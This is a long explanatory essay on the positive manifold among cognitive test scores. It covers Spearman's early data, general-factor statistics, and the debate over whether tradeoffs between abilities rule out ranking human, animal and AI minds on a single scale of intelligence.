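# The positive manifold: do cognitive abilities rise together?

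## What is the positive manifold, and what do its numbers mean?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at mentally rotating shapes, repeating digits backwards and finding the rule in a row of abstract figures, although these tasks seem to have little in common. In a varied battery of tests, every pair of tests correlates positively across the people who took them, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025) count it among the most consistently replicated findings in psychology in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*. Researchers have also reported similar patterns in some other animals and in AI models.

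The positive manifold bears on whether intelligence fits on a single scale. If a mind could get better at one kind of thinking only by getting worse at another, it would make little sense to call one mind more intelligent than another overall, and we could only list what each was good at. The positive manifold looks like evidence against such a trade-off, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the correlations measure, which is narrower than it first appears.

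### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to connect simple laboratory tests with intelligence. At Columbia University, for example, the average correlation between such tests and students' marks was only 0.06. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman blamed careless measurement and set out to measure more carefully.

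Spearman began with the twenty-four oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. Each child came to his house alone and judged which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Spearman recorded the smallest difference that the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. For intelligence he used three rankings, one of cleverness in school and two of common sense out of school. He got the common sense rankings by questioning the two oldest children about their classmates. The nine correlations between the three sense measures and the three rankings were all positive, ranging from 0.25 to 0.47 with an average of 0.38.

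At a preparatory school for boys he had examination results to work with. He adjusted the boys' places in each subject for age, tested their hearing for pitch and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. Because music lessons sharpen the ear, he confined the main analysis to the twenty-two boys who took them. These are the correlations he observed:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
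|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Musical ability correlates more strongly with Classics than with the ability to tell pitches apart.

The other results were weaker. A hurried group test of sight and weight at the same preparatory school gave correlations with school place of only 0.13 and 0.12. Among the younger village children, pitch discrimination correlated negatively with the schoolmaster's grading, at −0.25. Spearman attributed the low figures to bad testing conditions and the negative one to age, since the older children heard better but got lower gradings. Allowing for age and measurement error changed −0.25 to +0.41, though he admitted that this series was too small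 to prove anything.

Spearman also drew a much bolder conclusion, that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function". He based it on a correction for measurement error. Unreliable tests understate the true correlation between two abilities, so he divided the observed correlation by an estimate of how reliable the tests were. In the village data this raised 0.38 to about 1, which would suggest that whatever the sensory tests shared was identical to whatever the intelligence rankings shared. A correction that multiplies the observed correlation by more than two and a half, in a sample of twenty-four, is weak support for so broad a conclusion, and the conclusion has held up less well than the raw pattern of correlations.

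### What a correlation of 0.45 means

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1. To compute it, express each person's score on each test as a distance from the average, positive if above and negative if below. Call the two distances *x* and *y*, multiply them for each person, and add up the products. People who are above average on both tests, or below on both, push the total up. People who are above on one and below on the other pull it down. Dividing by a measure of how widely the scores spread keeps the result within its limits:

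r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

When the correlation between two tests is zero, a high score on one gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other. On some tests, such as reaction time, a lower score is better, so researchers reverse the sign of those scores before checking whether all the correlations are positive.

A typical correlation between two cognitive tests is r = 0.45. The standard deviation is the usual unit for distance from the average, and on a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the middle. If vocabulary and mental rotation correlate at 0.45, someone one standard deviation above average in vocabulary should, on average, be 0.45 of a standard deviation above average in mental rotation. About 65 of every 100 people who are above average on the first test will also be above average on the second, compared with 50 if the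 tests were unrelated.

That leaves 35 who are not. A positive correlation is a tendency across many people, so many individuals can still have lopsided profiles. The best musician in Spearman's preparatory school ranked well down the school intellectually, and Spearman saw no conflict in this. He wrote of a correlation that "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them".

### From many correlations to one figure

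A battery of ten tests has forty-five correlations, which is too many to take in at once. The simplest summary is the first principal component: the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the largest share of their variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it measures how far people's scores spread out. If every test has a variance of 1, ten tests have a total variance of 10, and the question is how much of that total a single composite score can carry. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or one could inflate the composite's variance just by using bigger weights.)

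The answer is easy to work out when all the tests correlate equally. Suppose there are n tests and every pair correlates at r. No test deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of 1/√n. The variance of the composite then has two sources. Each test contributes 1/n on its own account, which comes to 1 over all n tests. Each pairing of one test with a different one contributes r/n, and there are n(n − 1) such pairings if one counts both orders, which comes to (n − 1)r. The composite's share of the total variance is therefore

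(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For ten tests at r = 0.45 this is (1 + 4.05)/10, or about 50%. Ten uncorrelated tests would give 10%, because a component can always account for at least one test's worth of variance. With four tests that minimum is 25%, so a large share from a short battery is less impressive than it looks. In practice the correlations always differ, but putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the true share. For Spearman's six measures, with an average correlation of 0.61, the share is at least 68%.

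A factor is similar to a component, but it is meant to account only for what the tests share. Factor analysis treats each test score as the sum of a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor covers. If one factor is all that two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. In the ten-test example, each loading must then be √0.45, or about 0.67, and the factor covers 45% of the variance. The component's figure is a little higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

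The two figures can differ widely when there are few tests. UK Biobank, a very large British health study, gives its volunteers short cognitive tests, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports both figures for four of them. The correlations ranged from about 0.30 to 0.41. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance and the general factor for 40%. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports 38.9% for a partly different set of four tests in 76,783 participants.

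These results are typical. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation in wide human batteries at about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share at 40 to 50%. These are not independent findings because, as the arithmetic above shows, the factor's share is the average correlation when a battery's correlations are roughly equal. The broadest evidence comes from the psychologist John Carroll, who re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. As Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Carroll found positive correlations throughout and a general component of around 40%, sometimes more, in every study, including those whose original investigators had reported no general factor.

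That 40% describes differences among the people tested. It does not mean that two fifths of anyone's mind is a general faculty. Narrower abilities and error account for more than half of the variance.

### Why a general factor always turns up

The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises the correlations among many cognitive tests. Psychologists estimate it with either of the methods just described. The name does not imply a cause, and inferring one requires caution because a general factor of this kind is mathematically guaranteed when all the correlations are positive.

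To see why, suppose the best composite gave some tests positive weights and others negative ones. Since the tests correlate positively, every pair with opposite weights would subtract from the composite's variance. Making all the weights positive would turn each subtraction into an addition and change nothing else, so the original composite could not have been the best. The weights in the first principal component must therefore all have the same sign, and every test must correlate positively with it. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* also derives this result from the positive manifold. Finding *g* in such data therefore summarizes the manifold but does not explain it.

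The biologist Stephen Jay Gould went further and argued that *g* was a necessary product of the statistics. Deary and colleagues rightly reject this, because nothing in the method makes the correlations positive. If people who were good with words were usually bad with shapes, the first component would have verbal people at one end and spatial people at the other. Some test batteries show no clear manifold. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, only a slight majority of the correlations were above zero and fewer than half reached 0.1. The researchers had deliberately included tasks that they did not expect to depend much on reasoning ability, so the result is not strong evidence against *g*, but it does show that the analysis does not produce a manifold from every set of scores.

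*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two interpretations of *g*. It may be like temperature, a real quantity that causes thermometer readings. Readings from a set of mediocre thermometers in many places will yield one strong factor, and that factor is temperature. Or *g* may be like an economic index, which condenses many measurements into one number but does not cause anything it summarises. A single factor in test scores is consistent with either interpretation, and it does not imply that the brain has one general intelligence module. Several quite different mechanisms could produce the same correlations.

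### Broad abilities

Some tests correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone can explain. Spearman found this when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. Each pair had something in common that the other pair lacked. Later researchers found many such clusters, and most now arrange abilities in a hierarchy. Single tests are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, which are groups of related skills such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), memory or processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g*, at the top, summarises what they share.

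The most widely used scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has 16 broad abilities, with a layer of narrow abilities beneath them. *Beyond Simple Averaging* gives the example of a puzzle made of figures in a grid, which measures induction. Induction is a narrow part of fluid reasoning, which in turn loads on *g*. Commercial tests are simpler. The manual for the WAIS-IV, an intelligence test for adults, sorts the test's 15 subtests under verbal ability, perceptual organisation, working memory and processing speed (*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*).

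A person can score well on a test because they are generally able, good at that type of task, good at the specific skill, or having a good day. Two people with the same standing on *g* can still have very different profiles of test scores.

### Between people, within a person, and between kinds of mind

Nearly every figure so far is a between-person correlation, which compares different individuals at one time. We cannot infer from it what happens within any one person. Among Spearman's schoolboys, for example, those who did well in Classics generally did well in French, with a correlation of 0.83. Even so, a boy who spent an extra hour on Latin grammar had one hour less for French verbs, and his French may well have suffered. Spearman appealed to something like this to explain the low correlations at universities, where students put their energy into the subjects that serve their main purpose.

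Within-person change, meaning how one person's abilities change relative to each other over time, therefore needs separate evidence from studies that train people or follow them for years. Some of that evidence points towards abilities changing together. Deary and colleagues report that speed, memory and reasoning tend to decline together in later life. But vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady over the same years, so a person's relative strengths change with age, as well as their overall level of ability.

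Comparisons between kinds of mind, such as a human, a chimpanzee and an AI model, are even further from what Spearman measured. The people in a test sample have much the same kind of brain, and whatever makes some of them score higher than others is not necessarily what separates one kind of mind from another. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that we can know that hours of training account for many of the differences between chess players and still know almost nothing about how anyone plays chess. Studies of dogs or orangutans don't by themselves justify comparisons between species, since they usually correlate scores among animals of one species, just as Spearman did among boys of one school. Mixing unlike groups in one sample can also change the result. Among the younger village children, differences in age were enough to reverse a correlation.

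## What is the tradeoff argument against a single scale of intelligence?

A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. No human can do this, although humans outdo squirrels at most other kinds of thinking. Some writers conclude that the squirrel has a different set of abilities from ours, rather than a lower place on a single scale of intelligence, and that a mind with all of its strengths and all of ours may be impossible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the argument this way in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. Scientists and philosophers have since made other versions of it.

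These versions mix three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The opposition claim is that raising one ability lowers others. The budget claim is that limited resources prevent any mind from being best at everything. The ranking claim is that minds with different profiles of ability cannot be ranked on one scale without weighting the abilities arbitrarily. The positive manifold directly contradicts only a strong form of the opposition claim.

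### Ladders and weights

Kelly objected to a chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a single line from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. He compared it to the mistaken picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. If intelligence had one dimension, he argued, we could put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order, and nobody has a measurement that does this. He concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because although cockroaches and humans have been evolving for equally long, as he pointed out, equal time doesn't make them equally good at anything in particular.

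Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. To measure this capacity with one number, someone has to list the types of task, measure performance on each and decide how much each one counts. Suppose one mind scores 10 on language and 4 on spatial tasks, while another scores 6 on both. The first mind scores higher overall if language gets more than a third of the total weight, and lower if it gets less. Nothing about the two minds determines what the weight should be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that for any choice of tasks, measures and weights, another choice is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

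They also say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The strength of the manifold is therefore relevant to their argument, at least for humans. They doubt that the manifold helps with other minds, because any correlations with IQ tests hold within one species. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman and subhuman skills in patterns unfamiliar to us, which they call strange intelligence.

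### Limited resources

Kelly took the budget claim from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably but none as well as a tool made for that job, and he expected the same of AI.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the claim more precise. If a system has a fixed amount of energy E and spreads it evenly over N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N grows. A system that puts all of E into a few tasks should beat it on those. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein shapes, whose gains came from training and design choices specific to that problem. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well as a specialist.

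Learning one task often helps with another, but the division by N assumes that it never does. A student who knows algebra, for example, has already learned some of what physics requires. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. When tasks compete for a network's capacity, learning one can worsen performance on another, an effect called "negative transfer". Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a generalist might equal the specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own.

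The budget claim is also a comparison between minds with equal resources. If performance on each of ten tasks equals the resources spent on it, a specialist that puts 30 units into one task beats a generalist that spreads 100 units evenly over all ten, by 30 to 10. A generalist with 400 units beats the same specialist by 40 to 30, and is well ahead on the other nine tasks too. A specialist with more resources could beat that generalist, so the budget claim still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular mind will stay ahead at something. Kelly thought it did, and predicted of future AI that "no one entity will do all we do better". Goldfeder and colleagues evidently disagree, since they propose that AI research aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

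They want to measure progress towards that goal by how fast a system learns new skills. This measure has the same ranking problem, because each of two systems may learn some skills faster than the other. They say only useful skills should count, but they don't define usefulness.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote that paper, had argued along the same lines in public a few months earlier. LeCun is a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. On a podcast in December 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. He said humans seem general to themselves but are highly specialised. His example was chess, which requires searching through many possible sequences of moves. He said "we suck" at this because human memory is too small.

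Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He called brains general because, like general-purpose computers, they could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

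Goldfeder and colleagues answered that brains always have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Hassabis accepts that real systems face such limits, and LeCun does not deny that people can learn an impressive range of things. They disagree mainly about which of these facts the word "general" should describe. The chess example also counts against another of Kelly's suggestions, that human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, because in chess, at least, the limit turned out to be far above the best human.

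### The no-free-lunch theorem

Several of these writers appeal to a mathematical result that seems to make tradeoffs unavoidable. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that an algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the others.

Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to guess the answer to a third. There are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever the first two answers are, the third is "yes" in one of the two remaining sets and "no" in the other. Every method of guessing is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases, including looking for a pattern and then betting against it. The same reasoning works for larger problems, so every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

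The proof gives equal weight to every possible set of answers, including those with no pattern. The result does not hold for most narrower sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state exactly when it holds for optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best of many candidate solutions. If every problem in a set counts equally, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set.

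Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With five candidates, each either good or bad, there are 32 possible problems and about 4.3 billion non-empty sets of them, of which only 63 qualify. Real problems usually have some order that shuffling the candidates would destroy. If a recipe is good with 50 grams of sugar, it will probably be nearly as good with 51, and a cook who relies on this will do better than one who tries amounts at random.

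*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Data with a pattern has low complexity, and such data is extremely rare among all possible data. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real datasets, however, usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether learners built for one domain could use the patterns in another. They took tables of data, on airline delays for example, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them and predicted better than guessing. A specialist might still have done better, but the result shows that a learner can be good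 at many unrelated real problems without being adapted to each of them.

When the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a similar reply. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that human brains work much better than those of other primates in a very broad range of environments, including some that natural selection never prepared them for. People can function on the Moon, for example, because learning from past experience works there too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also objected to Chollet's article, described the theorem as a trivial statement about random problems.

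### Abilities as coupled sliders

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He treats it as one example of a broader principle in an essay first published in 2017 and later updated in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that adapting a brain or a network to do one thing implicitly makes it worse at something else. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in that species' own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such a creature, but it could not exist. Unlike Kelly, he accepts that one could in principle rank minds by their performance on all possible problems, with simple problems counting for more, but he denies that anything could score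 extremely high.

Hoel has also described abilities as sliders that are coupled, mostly negatively, so that raising attention might lower memory. This opposition claim is much stronger than the claim that nobody can be best at everything.

Hoel offered evidence from AI that networks trained on one task did badly at others, and that in a study of simple game-playing programs, none did well across the full selection of games. This evidence is weaker now, because single systems can do very well at multiple tasks, as Hoel acknowledges in an update. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

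Research on drugs meant to improve thinking offers better evidence. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study by Farah and colleagues, amphetamines raised low performers' scores on a test of creative association and lowered those of high performers. Effects like these often follow an inverted U, in which performance rises with the dose up to a point and then falls.

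An inverted U does not by itself show that two abilities compete, because too much focus can hurt performance on the same task that some focus helps. When people name as many animals as possible in a minute, someone who moves on from farm animals too soon misses names that would have come easily, while someone who stays too long gets stuck searching for the last few. A drug that increases persistence will help the first person and hurt the second.

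A strength in one area also sometimes comes with a weakness in another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered each change of expression as a different pattern. People with high working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are meant to ignore. But working memory also correlates positively with performance on many cognitive tests, so a disadvantage in one task can exist alongside advantages in many others.

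Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect such tradeoffs. Suppose that two abilities depend on the same biological trait, that changing it in one direction helps one ability and harms the other, and that each ability has diminishing returns. Natural selection will tend to push the trait to the point where the benefit of a little more of the first ability equals the harm from losing some of the second. Beyond that point, the losses outweigh the gains. How much this limits us depends on whether evolution has already found the best balance, and on whose standard we use to judge what is best.

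### What each claim predicts about correlations

In its strongest form, the opposition claim would mean that every gain in one ability is paid for in full by losses in others, and that everyone has the same total. The correlations then have to be negative. Take n abilities that vary equally, with the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of their total is n + n(n − 1)r. If everyone has the same total, this variance is zero, and so

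r = −1/(n − 1)

The lowest possible average correlation is −1 for two abilities and about −0.11 for ten, so even a perfect tradeoff would produce only a mildly negative average in a large battery of tests. The typical correlation is about +0.45, far above that limit. However, if people differ in their total ability, abilities can trade off within each person and still correlate positively across people. The positive manifold therefore rules out only the strong form of the argument, in which everyone has the same total.

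The budget claim doesn't determine whether abilities correlate positively or negatively. If everyone had the same budget and used all of it on the tested abilities, the result would be the same as above. But the claim doesn't require equal budgets, and people with larger budgets could do better at everything.

The ranking claim requires only that the correlations fall short of 1. At exactly 1, every set of weights would put people in the same order. How far short they fall affects how often the choice of weights can matter. Pick two people at random and give them ten tests. If the tests are uncorrelated and the scores follow a bell curve, one person will beat the other on all ten in only 0.2% of pairs. If every correlation is 0.5, near the top of the usual range for human batteries, the figure is 2/11, or 18%. The manifold makes clear-cut rankings about ninety times as common, and still leaves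 more than four pairs in five for which some choice of weights would reverse the order. (Measurement error is responsible for some of those reversals.)

| Claim | Who makes it | Correlations it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | Hoel; in a weaker form, Goldfeder and colleagues | Negative if the tradeoff is complete and everyone has the same total; otherwise either sign |
| Budget | Kelly, Hoel, Goldfeder and colleagues | No particular sign |
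| Ranking | Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Anything below 1 |

### Evolved limits and designed minds

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Kaura, uses the positive correlations to argue against Hoel. Kaura points out that abilities seem to correlate in most people, and that the lopsided profiles of savants appear only at the extremes. Most areas of cognition do not conflict in principle and often seem to support one another. This is a good objection to the claim that the sliders are mostly negatively coupled across the whole population. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone raised one ability in one person, because correlations between people do not measure that.

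The rest of Kaura's case, which does not depend on correlations, is that the limits on human intelligence come largely from biology. If neurons were much smaller, random firing would start to disrupt them. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a bigger brain takes longer to coordinate. Kaura concedes that a system built from other materials would have its own limits, but there is no reason to expect them to be near the human level. Such a system might also be able to switch between ways of thinking. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with the balance they have, whereas a designed system could perhaps turn one down while using the other.

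Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a more systematic way to tell which limits can be moved, though they discuss improving humans, not AI. They ask of any proposed improvement why we have not already evolved it if it is so good. They take this challenge seriously because attempts to alter complex evolved systems often go wrong, and they describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

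Conditions may have changed since the tradeoff evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in a newborn. Supplying that energy was hard when food was scarce, but it is much easier for people who have plenty. Babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal, but caesarean sections have loosened that limit. Natural selection also favours traits that leave more descendants, which may not be the traits we value. Some useful designs may also have needed materials or techniques that natural selection could not produce.

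Each answer seems to apply more strongly to a machine, which can draw power from a grid and does not have to fit through a birth canal. But each limit needs its own argument. Bostrom and Sandberg themselves warn that a drug that reduces sleep might do harm, because sleep serves purposes other than saving energy and we understand them poorly. Removing the limit set by the birth canal also does not settle whether good memory interferes with abstraction in any system that has both.

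### More capable without an exact ranking

None of this affects the ranking claim, which would hold even if abilities never competed. People usually reply that the claim is true but doesn't matter much. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* borrows a mock proof from the parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody's argument is that largeness might mean height, weight or volume, and people differ on all of them, so any future machine will surely be larger in some ways and smaller in others. The argument is absurd because some machines are larger than people on every measure anyone cares about.

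The same can be true, or nearly true, of minds. In the earlier example, a mind with scores of 10 and 4 beat a mind with 6 and 6 only if language counted for more than a third of the total. If the first mind's language score were 100, it would win if language counted for more than about 2%. Almost every weighting would then favour it, although a score based only on each mind's weakest ability would still favour the other. AGI Friday makes a similar comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may be better at a few specific mental tasks, and nobody could name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp, but humans can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

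Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this for clear cases. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", which is already a kind of ranking. But they reject a scale that would also rank the mixed cases. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop AGI Friday's argument, thinks such cases will persist because he expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us.

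## How strong and how widespread are the correlations in people and other animals?

John Carroll's 1993 re-analysis of human test scores used more than 460 data sets. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, credit it with making the general factor widely accepted. *The comparative analysis of intelligence*, a 2020 review, counts the uniformly positive correlations among cognitive tasks as one of the key findings in intelligence research.

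Carroll also noticed that a general factor depends partly on which tests go into it. If a battery is mostly vocabulary and reading, its general factor will partly measure verbal ability, and might be quite different from another battery's. In 2004 Johnson and colleagues checked this with people who had all taken three batteries, and found that the three general factors correlated perfectly. They tried again under harder conditions in *Still just 1 g* (2008). The sample was 500 Dutch seamen with a fairly narrow range of ability, and the five batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or above, except with the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four very similar tasks. The lowest correlation with that factor was 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests*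 (2013) also reports strong correlations between the general factors of six tests for children.

Figures like 0.95 are less surprising than they look. Suppose two batteries have n tests each, and every pair of tests correlates at r, including pairs from different batteries. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If every pair of tests in two ten-test batteries correlates 0.45, the total scores on the two batteries correlate 0.89, and this correlation approaches 1 as the batteries get longer. Close agreement between general factors from different batteries therefore doesn't show that the factors have a single cause, though it does show that the positive correlations extend from one battery to another, even when the batteries contain very different tests.

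### Outside Western countries

If the general factor were a product of Western culture, it should be hardest to find in poorer countries outside the West. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked for it there in data collected by other researchers. Warne later summarised the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of RIOT IQ, which sells an intelligence test. The 97 data sets covered 50,103 people in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. The first analysis found a single factor in 71 of them and several factors in the other 26. In 23 of those 26, a second analysis found a general factor behind the several. These 23 are weaker evidence, because a second analysis must find a general factor whenever the first factors all correlate positively.

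*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive and large in a sample of 217 adults in Ecuador.

These findings don't rank societies by ability. In a note on the annotation website Hypothesis (2019), Warne highlighted a passage in the article explaining that comparing societies' abilities would first require evidence that a test works the same way in each culture. The data also don't cover untested skills. Some cross-cultural psychologists think Western tests miss behaviour that is highly intelligent in its own setting, and we don't know how strongly such behaviour correlates with test scores.

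### Do test makers build the pattern in?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that the correlations partly reflect how psychologists choose their tests. Psychologists write tests that seem to require intelligence, find that the scores correlate, and extract a general factor. They then accept a new test only if it correlates with that factor, and cite the correlations as evidence that the factor is real. Shalizi guesses that psychologists would now reject an intelligence test that correlated poorly with the established ones, however much intelligence it required.

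Selecting tests in this way can make the general factor look stronger. Shalizi showed this with made-up scores on five tests whose correlations he drew at random from positive numbers. One factor accounted for 56% of the variance. When he dropped the test that fitted it worst, the figure rose to 68%.

Making all the correlations positive in the first place by selecting tests is much harder. If a separate coin toss decided the sign of each correlation, only one set of ten tests in about 35 trillion would have all forty-five correlations positive. A test maker would have to try out more than a hundred tests before expecting to find one such set, and would then discard about nine tests in ten. Anyone who doubted the manifold could use the discarded tests to refute it. Shalizi himself accepts that almost any battery of tests of mental abilities, skills and knowledge will show positive correlations.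 He mainly argues, using a model by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, that such correlations do not require a single common cause.

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer made a subtler version of the objection at Cato Unbound (2007). Questions about ability have correct answers, unlike questions about attitudes, and Turkheimer thinks positive correlations are a good way to define an ability test. He also pointed out that even if two abilities were completely unrelated, tests that each drew on both would still correlate positively. In his example, though, a test of only one ability would not correlate with a test of only the other. One way to find out whether abilities are separate is therefore to build tests that each measure one ability as purely as possible.

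*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous reply to Shalizi, argues that he has the history almost backwards, because some of the greatest test makers spent their careers trying to disprove the positive manifold. Louis Thurstone, for example, proposed seven separate primary abilities in 1938. In his early analyses, he required factors to be uncorrelated and found as many as thirteen, which he took as a refutation of Spearman. A re-analysis showed that a general factor fitted his data just as well, and Thurstone later allowed his factors to correlate.

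J. P. Guilford classified abilities by the kind of material, the mental operation and the form of the result, which gave 150 possible abilities, and he reported many correlations close to zero. However, many of the people he tested were air cadets and student officers, whom the armed forces had already selected for ability. Selection like this can hide a correlation. In Shalizi's simulated data, the correlation between two tests fell from 0.24 to 0.02 when he kept only the people who scored above 120 on one of them, where the average was 100.

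*The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Howard Gardner and colleagues, describes Gardner's theory that people have eight or more "relatively autonomous intelligences", including musical, spatial and bodily-kinesthetic intelligence (skill in using the body). In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one test of self-understanding did not. The tests also formed a positive manifold with a large general factor. One of the two tests most closely related to that factor was a classification task that Visser chose to measure naturalistic intelligence, the ability to recognise and sort things in nature. Gardner responded to these findings, and Visser, Ashton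 and Vernon replied in *g and the measurement of Multiple Intelligences* (2006).

With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so Visser could have missed some weak relationships. Spearman had found a much stronger correlation between music and school subjects, but in only twenty-two boys.

Correlations also vary widely among ordinary intelligence tests. When a group of people in Scotland took the WAIS-R, an older version of the WAIS-IV, vocabulary correlated at 0.72 with general knowledge, while repeating digits correlated at only 0.14 with assembling puzzles. Tests of rote memory tend to have lower loadings on *g* than equally difficult tests of reasoning. The manifold is therefore strongest for reasoning and verbal knowledge, weaker for simple memory, and may disappear for music and physical coordination. Visser found no significant correlation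 for those last two, positive or negative, whereas a complete tradeoff would produce negative correlations.

### Individuals within a species

Researchers can give an animal a battery of tasks, much as Spearman tested children. Mice often take a standard set of five: learning to fear a signal, avoiding something unpleasant, finding their way through a maze, telling odours apart and using landmarks to navigate in water. Burkart and colleagues collected studies of this kind and found that one factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in rodents' scores. In a study of 241 mice, it accounted for 38%. In another study, of 43 mice, the factor did not correlate with direct measures of fear, general activity or physical ability. Fear was worth checking because it could in principle produce such a factor, if frightened mice did badly at everything. Not every study has found a general factor.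 In one group of 60 mice, the first component accounted for only 19% of the variance.

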